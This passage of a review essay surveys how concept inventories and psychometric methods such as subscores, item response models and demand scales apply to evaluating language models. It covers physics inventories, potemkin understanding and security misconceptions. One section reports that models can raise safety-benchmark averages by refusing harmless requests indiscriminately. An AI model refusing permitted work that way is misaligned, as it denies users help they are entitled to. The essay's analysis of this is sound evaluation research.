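These predictions hold only if each model applies its misconception consistently. Students often apply theirs inconsistently, which is one reason for a long dispute about the Force Concept Inventory.

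### Whether the total measures one concept

Teachers usually report a total out of 30, as if the questions all measured a single concept of force. In 1995, Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller challenged this with factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that the same students tend to get right. They found the questions only loosely related and doubted that the total measured one concept. Hestenes and Ibrahim Halloun replied that the concept is coherent in Newton's theory, but that one shouldn't expect the same coherence in the answers of beginners whose ideas are still fragmentary.

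Both sides could be right, because a high total is much less ambiguous than a middling one. On a 30-question test, there are only 30 ways to get 29 questions right, but about 155 million ways to get 15 right. Two students who each score 15 may have few correct answers in common.

Some researchers now look for several skills in the same answers. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026) uses a Q-matrix, a table of the skills that each question requires, and tests whether the same table works in different countries.

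### Models' scores on physics inventories

In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer (2023) gave ChatGPT the Force Concept Inventory in January 2023, with descriptions in place of the figures. It scored 18 out of 30, about the level at which students begin to grasp Newtonian physics.

He traced eight of ChatGPT's 12 wrong answers to specific confusions, most of them also seen in beginning students. In four, it ignored an object's earlier motion when a new force acted on it, or had the object return to that motion once the force stopped. In two, it described an active object as exerting more force than a passive one, and in two more it seemed to confuse individual forces with the net force.

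Scores rose quickly after that. *AI and the FCI* (West, 2023) adapted 23 of the questions and left out seven that depended on figures. ChatGPT-3.5 got roughly 60% to 65% right, while GPT-4, released that March, performed nearly as well as an expert.

Figures were harder for the models than text. In *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI*, Babayeva, Dunlap and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models the full English test, with its images, five times each. GPT-4o averaged 77% and o1 averaged 84%. Neither model made a mistake on the 19 questions a student can answer without the image. On the other 11, GPT-4o got 38% right and o1 got 56%. The models misread arrows, mixed up curved and straight paths, and miscounted points.

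*Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on screenshots of 54 physics inventories in 35 languages. The model averaged 71% in English and beat the average undergraduate in most comparisons. On the Force Concept Inventory, its scores ranged from 20% in Punjabi, no better than guessing, to 74% in Polish and Portuguese. But when Babayeva and colleagues gave a slightly later version of GPT-4o the inventory as machine-translated Punjabi text, it scored 63%. The 20% score was therefore probably due more to difficulty reading Punjabi from an image than to misconceptions about force.

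GPT-4o also tended to repeat its mistakes. Kortemeyer and colleagues submitted each question three times. When all three answers were wrong, they were identical 53% of the time, compared with the roughly 6% (¼ × ¼) expected if the model had chosen at random among four wrong options. Either a misconception or misreading the diagram in the same way each time would produce this consistency.

*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) reports newer scores and tries to separate these causes. In December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave three models 21 questions about relative motion, 30 times each, and asked them to describe the image and explain their reasoning before answering. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, compared with 62% for 267 first-year students. GPT-5.2 scored low partly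 because the researchers had turned off its reasoning mode. With reasoning on, it scored 85% to 86%.

One question asks how fast a drone flying across a river appears to move to someone on a passing boat. About 84% of the students got it right, but GPT-5.2 wrongly answered all 30 times that it depended on the exact speeds. Turning on reasoning hardly helped. A teacher might conclude that a student who gave this answer couldn't combine velocities. GPT-5.2 combined them correctly in its written reasoning, but it had misread the drone's direction in the diagram.

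On the five questions where GPT-5.2 scored below 50%, its most common wrong option never matched the students' most common wrong option. The models also sometimes chose the right option despite a mistake. Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed one diagram in 23 of 30 answers but got the question right every time.

The newer models' errors resemble students' errors less than ChatGPT's did in 2023. Some of that change comes from the format, because Kortemeyer replaced the figures with words, so ChatGPT had no diagrams to misread.

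*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) also looks for the step at which a model fails. It tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on physics with altered laws, including a world where force equals mass times velocity. The models had to find a law, state it, make predictions from it and review the result. The study covers only 45 trials, but it argues that a physics benchmark should identify which of these steps went wrong instead of reporting "another decimal of aggregate accuracy".

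### Whether the models had seen the questions

West thought it unlikely that ChatGPT had seen the Force Concept Inventory in training, because the test's publishers restrict access, many of the online copies are scanned images, and the answers usually appear separately from the questions. He also checked that Common Crawl, a large collection of web text used in training, had not indexed the sites he knew might contain solutions.

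That evidence is only suggestive, because West couldn't check sites he didn't know about. Tufino and colleagues point out that people have been posting the questions and answers online for decades.

Two results are evidence against pure memorization. Kortemeyer changed the scenario and the order of the options in one question, and ChatGPT still answered it correctly. Babayeva and colleagues got similar evidence by accident, from translation errors. In a Somali version of one question, a force acted against an object's motion instead of perpendicular to it. GPT-4o chose the right option for the altered question instead of the answer in the official key, which a model that had only memorized the key would have given.

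The inventory that Tufino and colleagues used had never been online in any form when they tested the models. This makes the two Gemini models' high scores better evidence of competence, though the physics is standard textbook material.

### Potemkin understanding

The writers of an inventory choose its wrong options from mistakes that students make. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that other human exams depend on human mistakes too, which makes them risky tests for models. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will write every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the error. If people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, a small set of questions can expose every misunderstanding.

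To make this precise, let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f labels each piece 1 if it is valid and 0 if not, and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l is the set that models can have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that, for every f in F_h,

if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

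A person who answers every keystone question correctly must therefore understand the concept. But a model's interpretation may lie outside F_h, so it can agree with f* on the whole keystone and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were only facades.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that human tests are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. This is a stronger claim than its formal result, which shows that a keystone works if F_l = F_h. A keystone would also work if models had misunderstandings that people don't have, as long as each one led to at least one wrong keystone answer. Experiments would have to measure how often models pass a keystone without understanding the concept.

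Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
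| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so a rate of 1 means the model did no better than guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an alternating rhyme scheme, then filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognized that the word didn't rhyme.

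The researchers also tested whether models contradict themselves more generally. They had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether the text fit the concept. On a scale where 0 is full consistency and 1 is equivalent to guessing, the models averaged 0.22. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03.

In a third test, models wrote new questions related to MMLU questions they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded their own answers. The average potemkin rate was 0.62, which means about 31% of the grades were not what they should have been. Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound because it misses wrong answers that a model grades as right. But it also counts every careless grading error as a failure to understand the concept. The rate for o3-mini was 0.66, although it had hardly contradicted itself in the previous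 test, so the two tests seem to measure different things.

One objection is that a correct definition doesn't prove understanding in people either. Bloom's taxonomy separates Understand from Apply, and physics teachers use concept inventories because students can pass ordinary exams without understanding force. Mancoridis and colleagues considered this objection and tried a stricter keystone, which also required correct answers to several classification questions. Performance on further questions improved only modestly. This answers the objection fairly well for classification, but it doesn't cover writing or editing examples.

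The tasks may also be hard for people. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of errors that nobody who understood the concept would make. Scores from people on the same tasks would be stronger evidence, especially for the psychology questions, which asked about biases in Reddit posts.

The models they tested, which also included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, are far behind those of late 2026, so these rates may be much too high for current models. Tufino and colleagues did not repeat the potemkin tests, but their results with newer models support the concern that a model's mistakes can differ from a student's. Even a student-like mistake can be misleading, because a model can make one when it is able to answer correctly. Kieser and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved the Force Concept Inventory accurately, but when they told it to answer like a student with a particular preconception,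 its answers resembled real students' in some respects.

### The misconceptions in BASKET

If models make mistakes that students don't, an inventory for models should start from the models' own answers. Siddiq and colleagues took a first step toward this with BASKET. They collected the answers that scored 60% or lower and labeled the error in each one using open coding, which means they started without a fixed list of labels and revised the labels as patterns emerged. They identified 51 misconception patterns across the six Bloom levels.

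| Bloom level | Misconception | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | MD5 is a form of encryption | MD5 computes a short fingerprint of data, which no key can turn back into the original |
| Understand | Confidentiality is the same as risk | Confidentiality is a goal, while risk concerns the chance and cost of harm |
| Apply | HTTPS prevents attacks that use malicious stored objects | HTTPS protects data in transit, including an attacker's data |
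| Analyze | Assertions in code are security controls | Assertions are debugging checks that programmers can switch off |
| Evaluate | HTTPS stops malicious scripts on a web page | The script can arrive over the same secure connection as the page |
| Create | Requiring a different type of web request keeps users out of one another's records | The site has to check what each user may see |

The belief that HTTPS protects against unrelated attacks appears at two levels. The belief that a common database tool completely prevents attackers from inserting their own commands also appears at two, Evaluate and Create. A misconception can therefore lower a model's scores at several levels without making it fail any of them. With τ at 0.6, a model could pass a level even if every answer scored three out of five, although all those answers would be included in the search for misconceptions.

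Siddiq and colleagues compared their list with published studies of students. Both students and models overestimate what encryption can do and confuse authentication (checking who a user is) with authorization (checking what that user may do). Siddiq and colleagues consider three errors more typical of models: inventing types of attack (such as "Distributed XSS"), making contradictory claims with great confidence, and crediting analysis tools with abilities they lack. The third seems less distinctive, since the student studies they cite also found students who believe that security tools automatically make systems secure.

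They deliberately call the list a taxonomy of misconceptions rather than a concept inventory. To turn it into an inventory, researchers would have to write questions with these errors as wrong options, check that models choose them for the expected reasons, and test the questions on models that were not used to compile the list. Asking a model for its reasons is less reliable than interviewing a student, because the model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer.

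Siddiq and colleagues describe the patterns they found as a snapshot of the models they tested. Validation could easily take longer than a model stays available. Tufino and colleagues tested a version of Gemini 3 Pro that Google withdrew less than four months after its release, so they had to use its successor for a follow-up check.

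## Reporting several abilities instead of one level

A level profile is more detailed than an average but less detailed than a list of misconceptions. It improves on the average only if the differences between its scores are larger than chance alone would produce, which is hard to tell when each score depends on a few items. Educational testing has a standard check for this because test users constantly ask for separate scores on the parts of a test, as Sinharay and Haberman (2008) note in *Reporting Subscores*.

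### When a separate score adds value

A subscore is the score on one part of a test, such as the Analyze questions. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposes guidelines for deciding whether to report one. Under these guidelines, a subscore adds value only if it predicts the true subscore better than the total score does. The true subscore is the average a person would get over many equivalent versions of that part. The total score can predict it better, even though some of its items test other things, because it has more items and is therefore less affected by chance.

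The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) is the share of the variation in true subscores that a predictor accounts for. The observed subscore's PRMSE equals its reliability, the share of its variation that is not noise. So a subscore has added value if its reliability is larger than the total score's PRMSE (Sinharay, 2019, *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*).

Suppose a test has two equal parts, Apply and Analyze, each with reliability r, and the true scores on the two parts have a correlation of c. The total's PRMSE for either part is then

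r(1 + c)² / (2(1 + rc))

The table shows how well three predictors would do for the true Analyze score if r is 0.8.

| Correlation between true scores | Analyze score alone | Total score | Both scores, with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

If the correlation is 0.7, the Analyze score adds value. If it is 0.9, the total score predicts a student's analysis skills better than the Analyze score does, even though half the items in the total test something else. In general, when two equal parts each have reliability r and their correlation is c, each part adds value if 1 − r is less than (1 − c²)/(2c). With a correlation of 0.9, each part would need a reliability above 0.89.

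Combining the subscore with the total score works best in either case. In *Comparison of Subscores Based on Classical Test Theory Methods*, Puhan, Sinharay and colleagues (2008) also found that these combined estimates were the most trustworthy.

Real subscores often fail the test. In a worked example from *Module 38 Subscores III Predicting Subscore Value* (2025), a subscore's reliability is 0.59, below the total's PRMSE of 0.68. Several subscores that testing programs report lack adequate quality, according to *Module 32 Subscores I A Statistical Overview* (2025). Averaging over many students doesn't necessarily help. In *Subscores for Institutions*, Haberman, Sinharay and Puhan (2006) found little support for reporting subscores for whole institutions on two tests.

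The check is also subject to sampling error, and *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method ignores this error. BASKET has so few models that the estimates of r and c would be too uncertain to support firm conclusions.

Haberman's test is about differences between test-takers. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower at Evaluate than at the other levels, the total score would predict the Evaluate scores very well, and the Evaluate subscore could fail the test. A buyer would still want to know about the 20-point drop. Failing the test is therefore a good reason not to rank models by a subscore, but it doesn't justify leaving out how models in general do at that level.

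### Higher-order questions in Massachusetts

Separate scores for the upper levels make sense only if some people are better at those levels than their other answers suggest. In *The Challenge of Capturing Higher-Order Thinking Skills at Scale*, Wang and Schueler (2026) looked for such a difference using more than 200 million answers from Massachusetts's English tests, taken by students in grades 3 to 8 and grade 10 from 2001 to 2023.

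They sorted the items by Webb's Depth of Knowledge, which has four levels (recall, skills and concepts, strategic thinking, and extended thinking), and counted the top two as higher-order. For example, identifying a word's part of speech is recall, while describing a character with evidence from the text is strategic thinking. They coded all 3,570 items whose text the state had released, and about 19% were higher-order. Two coders agreed 95.5% of the time on whether an item was higher-order.

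For each of 133 versions of the test, Wang and Schueler compared a statistical model with one English ability to a model with two correlated abilities, one for each kind of item. The one-ability model fit all 133 versions well, and the two-ability model reached a solution for 100. The correlation between the two abilities averaged 0.86 on the tests used until 2014, ranging from 0.66 to 0.99. It averaged 0.97 on the tests used since 2017, which have more higher-order items.

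By the formula for two equal parts, a correlation of 0.86 requires reliabilities above 0.85, and a correlation of 0.97 requires reliabilities above 0.97, which is very high even for a full-length test. Wang and Schueler advise against separating the two skills on the newer tests and many of the older ones, but they think it can be done on some older tests.

Grade 10 scores on the older tests give some support for this exception. Among students with the same lower-order score, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the higher-order items attended schools where college enrollment was 1.26 percentage points higher. The corresponding difference for lower-order items was 5.36 points. The higher-order score therefore adds to the prediction, but much less than the lower-order score does.

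Part of what it adds may be writing ability, because students had to write their own answers to 47% of the higher-order items and none of the lower-order ones. But the state designed these tests to measure a single ability, so they may understate how distinct the two skills are.

Wang and Schueler also compared grade 10 students' scores on lower-order and higher-order items about the same learning standard. Students got full marks on both in 31.8% of cases, and got nearly all the higher-order points but almost none of the lower-order ones in only 2.2%. They take this as evidence that lower-order skills come first. But the higher-order items were somewhat harder on average, and good readers tend to do well on both kinds, so the second pattern would be rare even without a hierarchy of skills.

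### Models with several abilities

Item response models can include more than one latent ability. With two, a common version is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

Here θ₁ might be knowledge of security and θ₂ skill at writing reports. The weights a₁ and a₂ describe how much an item depends on each ability, and d describes how hard the item is. Strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other. For example, if both weights are 1 and d is 2, someone with abilities of 2 and 0 has the same 50% chance of success as someone with abilities of 1 and 1.

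On some tasks, strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in the other, so another version of the model multiplies two separate probabilities, one for each ability. If the task has a difficulty of 0 on both scales, the person with abilities of 2 and 0 succeeds 44% of the time (0.88 × 0.50) and the person with abilities of 1 and 1 succeeds 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73). Both people's abilities add up to 2, so reporting only the sum would hide the advantage of the even profile.

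Diagnostic models treat each skill as something a test-taker either has or lacks. Pattisapu Fox and Golden used one of these, the DINA model, for their psychology exams. In this model, someone with every skill an item requires answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. Everyone else answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess.

Suppose s is 0.1, g is 0.25, and half of all test-takers have a certain skill. Someone correctly answers two of the three items that require it. The probability of that pattern is 0.081 with the skill (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) and 0.047 without it (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75), so the probability that the person has the skill is 63%. Three right answers would raise this to 98%. A report can give these probabilities for every skill, which shows the uncertainty in a short test's results better than a pass or fail does.

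A diagnostic model could also test the assumption behind the knowledge boundary, which is that mastering one Bloom level requires mastering all the levels below it. Researchers could treat each level as a skill and fit the model twice, once with all 64 combinations of mastered levels and once with only the seven that fit this strict hierarchy. If the restricted version fits about as well, reporting a single level loses little information. However, few AI benchmarks have enough test-takers for this comparison.

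### Three factors in safety benchmarks

Large collections of AI results can show whether one ability is enough to explain them. In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues reported results for 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 items in total, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. For each benchmark, they fitted a two-parameter model to estimate every language model's ability. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores to find how many underlying abilities the eight estimates reflect.

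One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three and named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. The choice of three factors is less certain than the rejection of a single factor. A different version of their main test favored two, and they acknowledge that they can't clearly decide between two and three.

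An average of the safety benchmarks would be misleading. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). A model can raise its average by refusing indiscriminately, because several benchmarks reward refusal and only one penalizes it. Arranging the benchmarks in levels wouldn't fix this, since a model that improves on one may get worse on another.

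These factors describe how models respond to risky requests, so they aren't evidence that Bloom levels are separate abilities. But they show that a suite of tests can measure several distinct things under one name.

### Models with nearly the same total

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied differences between models with similar totals. They used the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 items from BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Their method extends the Rasch model by placing models and items on a two-dimensional map:

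P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b − D)))

D is the distance between the model and the item on the map. A model does better than its overall ability suggests on items near it and worse on items far away. Two models can therefore have the same overall ability but different strengths.

In one pair, a small Phi-3 model got 3,253 items right and a DeepSeek model got 3,239, but on 2,158 items only one of the two was right. (If their answers had been unrelated, the expected number would be about 2,830.) Phi led by 92% to 56% on a task about the order of adjectives, and DeepSeek led by 56% to 22% on one about geometric shapes. The two models have almost the same average accuracy, although they suit different tasks.

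Some of the differences on the map have little to do with reasoning. On a task called Web of Lies, a model named BgGPT was right on all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and on none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse, and both scored about 50%. If one Bloom level had mostly "Yes" items and the next mostly "No" items, BgGPT would seem to have mastered the first and failed the second. A profile can therefore show a repeatable difference between levels that doesn't reflect a difference in ability.

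To check whether the map captures more than such habits, Luo and colleagues held out some of 100 models' answers and predicted them. Their baseline already accounted for each model's tendencies by task and correct answer. Adding the map lowered the log loss, a penalty for giving the actual result low probability, from 0.354 to 0.332. This is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the actual result from about 70% to 72%. The gain is small but appeared in all ten repetitions. The test covered only new pairings of models and items already in the data, which are easier to predict than results on a new task.

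### Rating tasks by what they demand

People usually consult a test score to predict how a model will do on tasks it hasn't been tested on. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues built a set of scales for this purpose in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; final version in *Nature*, 2026).

Each task gets a rating on 18 kinds of demand, rather than the single level that Bloom's taxonomy gives it. Eleven are general capabilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five are areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences. The other two are how unusual the task is and how much material it involves. Each scale currently runs from 0 (no demand) to "5 or more". As a rule of thumb, each one-level increase should cut the number of people who can solve a task to about a tenth. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

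GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, following written descriptions with examples for each level. On a sample of items, its agreement with five of the researchers averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

A model then gets a separate level on each scale. To find its level for logical reasoning, Zhou and colleagues take the items that place no higher demand on any other ability, plot the model's success rate against the level of reasoning required, and find where a fitted curve passes 50%. An ability of 4 means the model solves about half the items at level 4. Siddiq and colleagues' thresholds of 60% to 80% are stricter, so the two kinds of level aren't directly comparable.

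Tasks and models share the same scales, so a reader can compare them. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Comparing averages would instead predict success, because the model's average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is 1.25.

The same comparison can explain some confusing real results. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 61.8% of the problems in OlymMATH Easy but 59.1% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that require less reasoning. The model probably scored lower on GPQA because those questions also require a lot of scientific knowledge.

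### Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested how well the ratings predict which items a model gets right. For each of 15 models, they trained a standard classifier on the ratings of some items and the model's results on them, then used it to predict results on other items. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen item the model got right receives a higher prediction than one it got wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

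The classifier averaged 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make predictions from the question text did about as well on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new ones. Average accuracy gives every item the same prediction, so by definition it scores 0.5 at telling a model's successes from its failures.

These good results support the task ratings more directly than the models' ability profiles, because the classifier learned from each model's item results and did not use the model's 18 abilities. Most of the tested models are weak by current standards, but the best ones still solved many items at the top level, so the scales would need harder items to describe models from late 2026.

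Zhou and colleagues also report that their ratings predict better than a taxonomy of learning levels, for which they cite Bloom's taxonomy. This is perhaps the most direct evidence that a task's Bloom level leaves out much of what makes the task hard for a model. It does not show whether a model's knowledge boundary predicts better or worse than its average.

In May 2026, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues used Bloom levels in *Beyond Confidence*, a study of which self-ratings best predict a model's wrong answers. They gave 12 models 38 tasks and asked them to rate each answer from 1 to 10 on seven questions, including how confident they were, how much effort the task took and how able they were to do it. Three other language models then labeled each task by Bloom level and in four other ways, with an average kappa of 0.57.

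The rating that best predicted failure depended on the kind of task. Effort was most often the best predictor for tasks that required complex reasoning, while confidence and ability did better for factual recall. Failures were also easier to predict on some kinds of task than on others, but this didn't follow the order of the levels. Evaluation and factual recall tasks were both among the more predictable. The result for Bloom levels is limited, because only one of the 38 tasks was at Remember and the researchers left it out of the comparison. The findings suggest that knowing the kind of task helps a user decide which rating to trust, whether or not the kinds can be ranked.

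No published study seems to have compared how well the boundary, the average and the level profile predict performance on unseen tasks. Such a comparison would need a few dozen models from different developers and items at all six levels in several subjects. Researchers would hold out some subjects and use the rest to calculate each model's three summaries, with τ fixed in advance. They would then use one summary at a time, together with each item's Bloom level, to predict each model's answers in the held-out subjects.

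Every prediction should also account for how hard each level is for models in general. Otherwise, the profile could beat the average just because all models do poorly on Evaluate. If models fail in order, the boundary should predict nearly as well as the profile. If a model's inversions carry over from one subject to another, the profile should predict clearly best. If the inversions are mostly noise or depend on the subject, the average should be hard to beat.

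### What a profile costs

A profile needs more items than an average does. Suppose a test has n items at each of six levels, and new tasks will be spread evenly over the levels. Let W be the mean of p(1 − p) over the levels, where p is a model's true score at a level, and let V be the mean squared gap between those scores and their average. Using the profile to estimate p at each level gives a mean squared error of W/n. Using the average gives V + W/(6n), because it has six times the data but ignores the gaps. The profile is more accurate when

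n > 5W/(6V)

If a model's true scores are 90% at five levels and 60% at the sixth, a profile with eight items per level estimates those scores more accurately than the average does. If the sixth score is 80%, the profile needs more than 61 items per level, or over 366 in total, to do so. A profile is therefore justified on a short test only when the gaps between levels are large. A weighted combination of the profile and the average, as in Haberman's approach, would do better than either.

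Choosing items well can shorten the tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a 25-item test for each of their three factors. On models they had not used to build the tests, the resulting rankings correlated at 0.83 to 0.94 with the rankings from the full benchmarks. For random sets of 25 items, the correlations were 0.67 to 0.90.

A profile also doesn't put models in a single order. One model is clearly better than another only if it leads on every score. In BASKET, one setting leads on every score in 16 of the 36 pairs of settings. Ranking the other 20 pairs requires deciding how much each level matters. The weights in an average determine how much each level counts, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend that evaluators who combine distinct abilities justify their weights.

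Zhou and colleagues suggest rating each new request by its demands and sending it to the model most likely to succeed, or refusing it if none is likely to. A company with several models could use their profiles this way without ranking the models overall.
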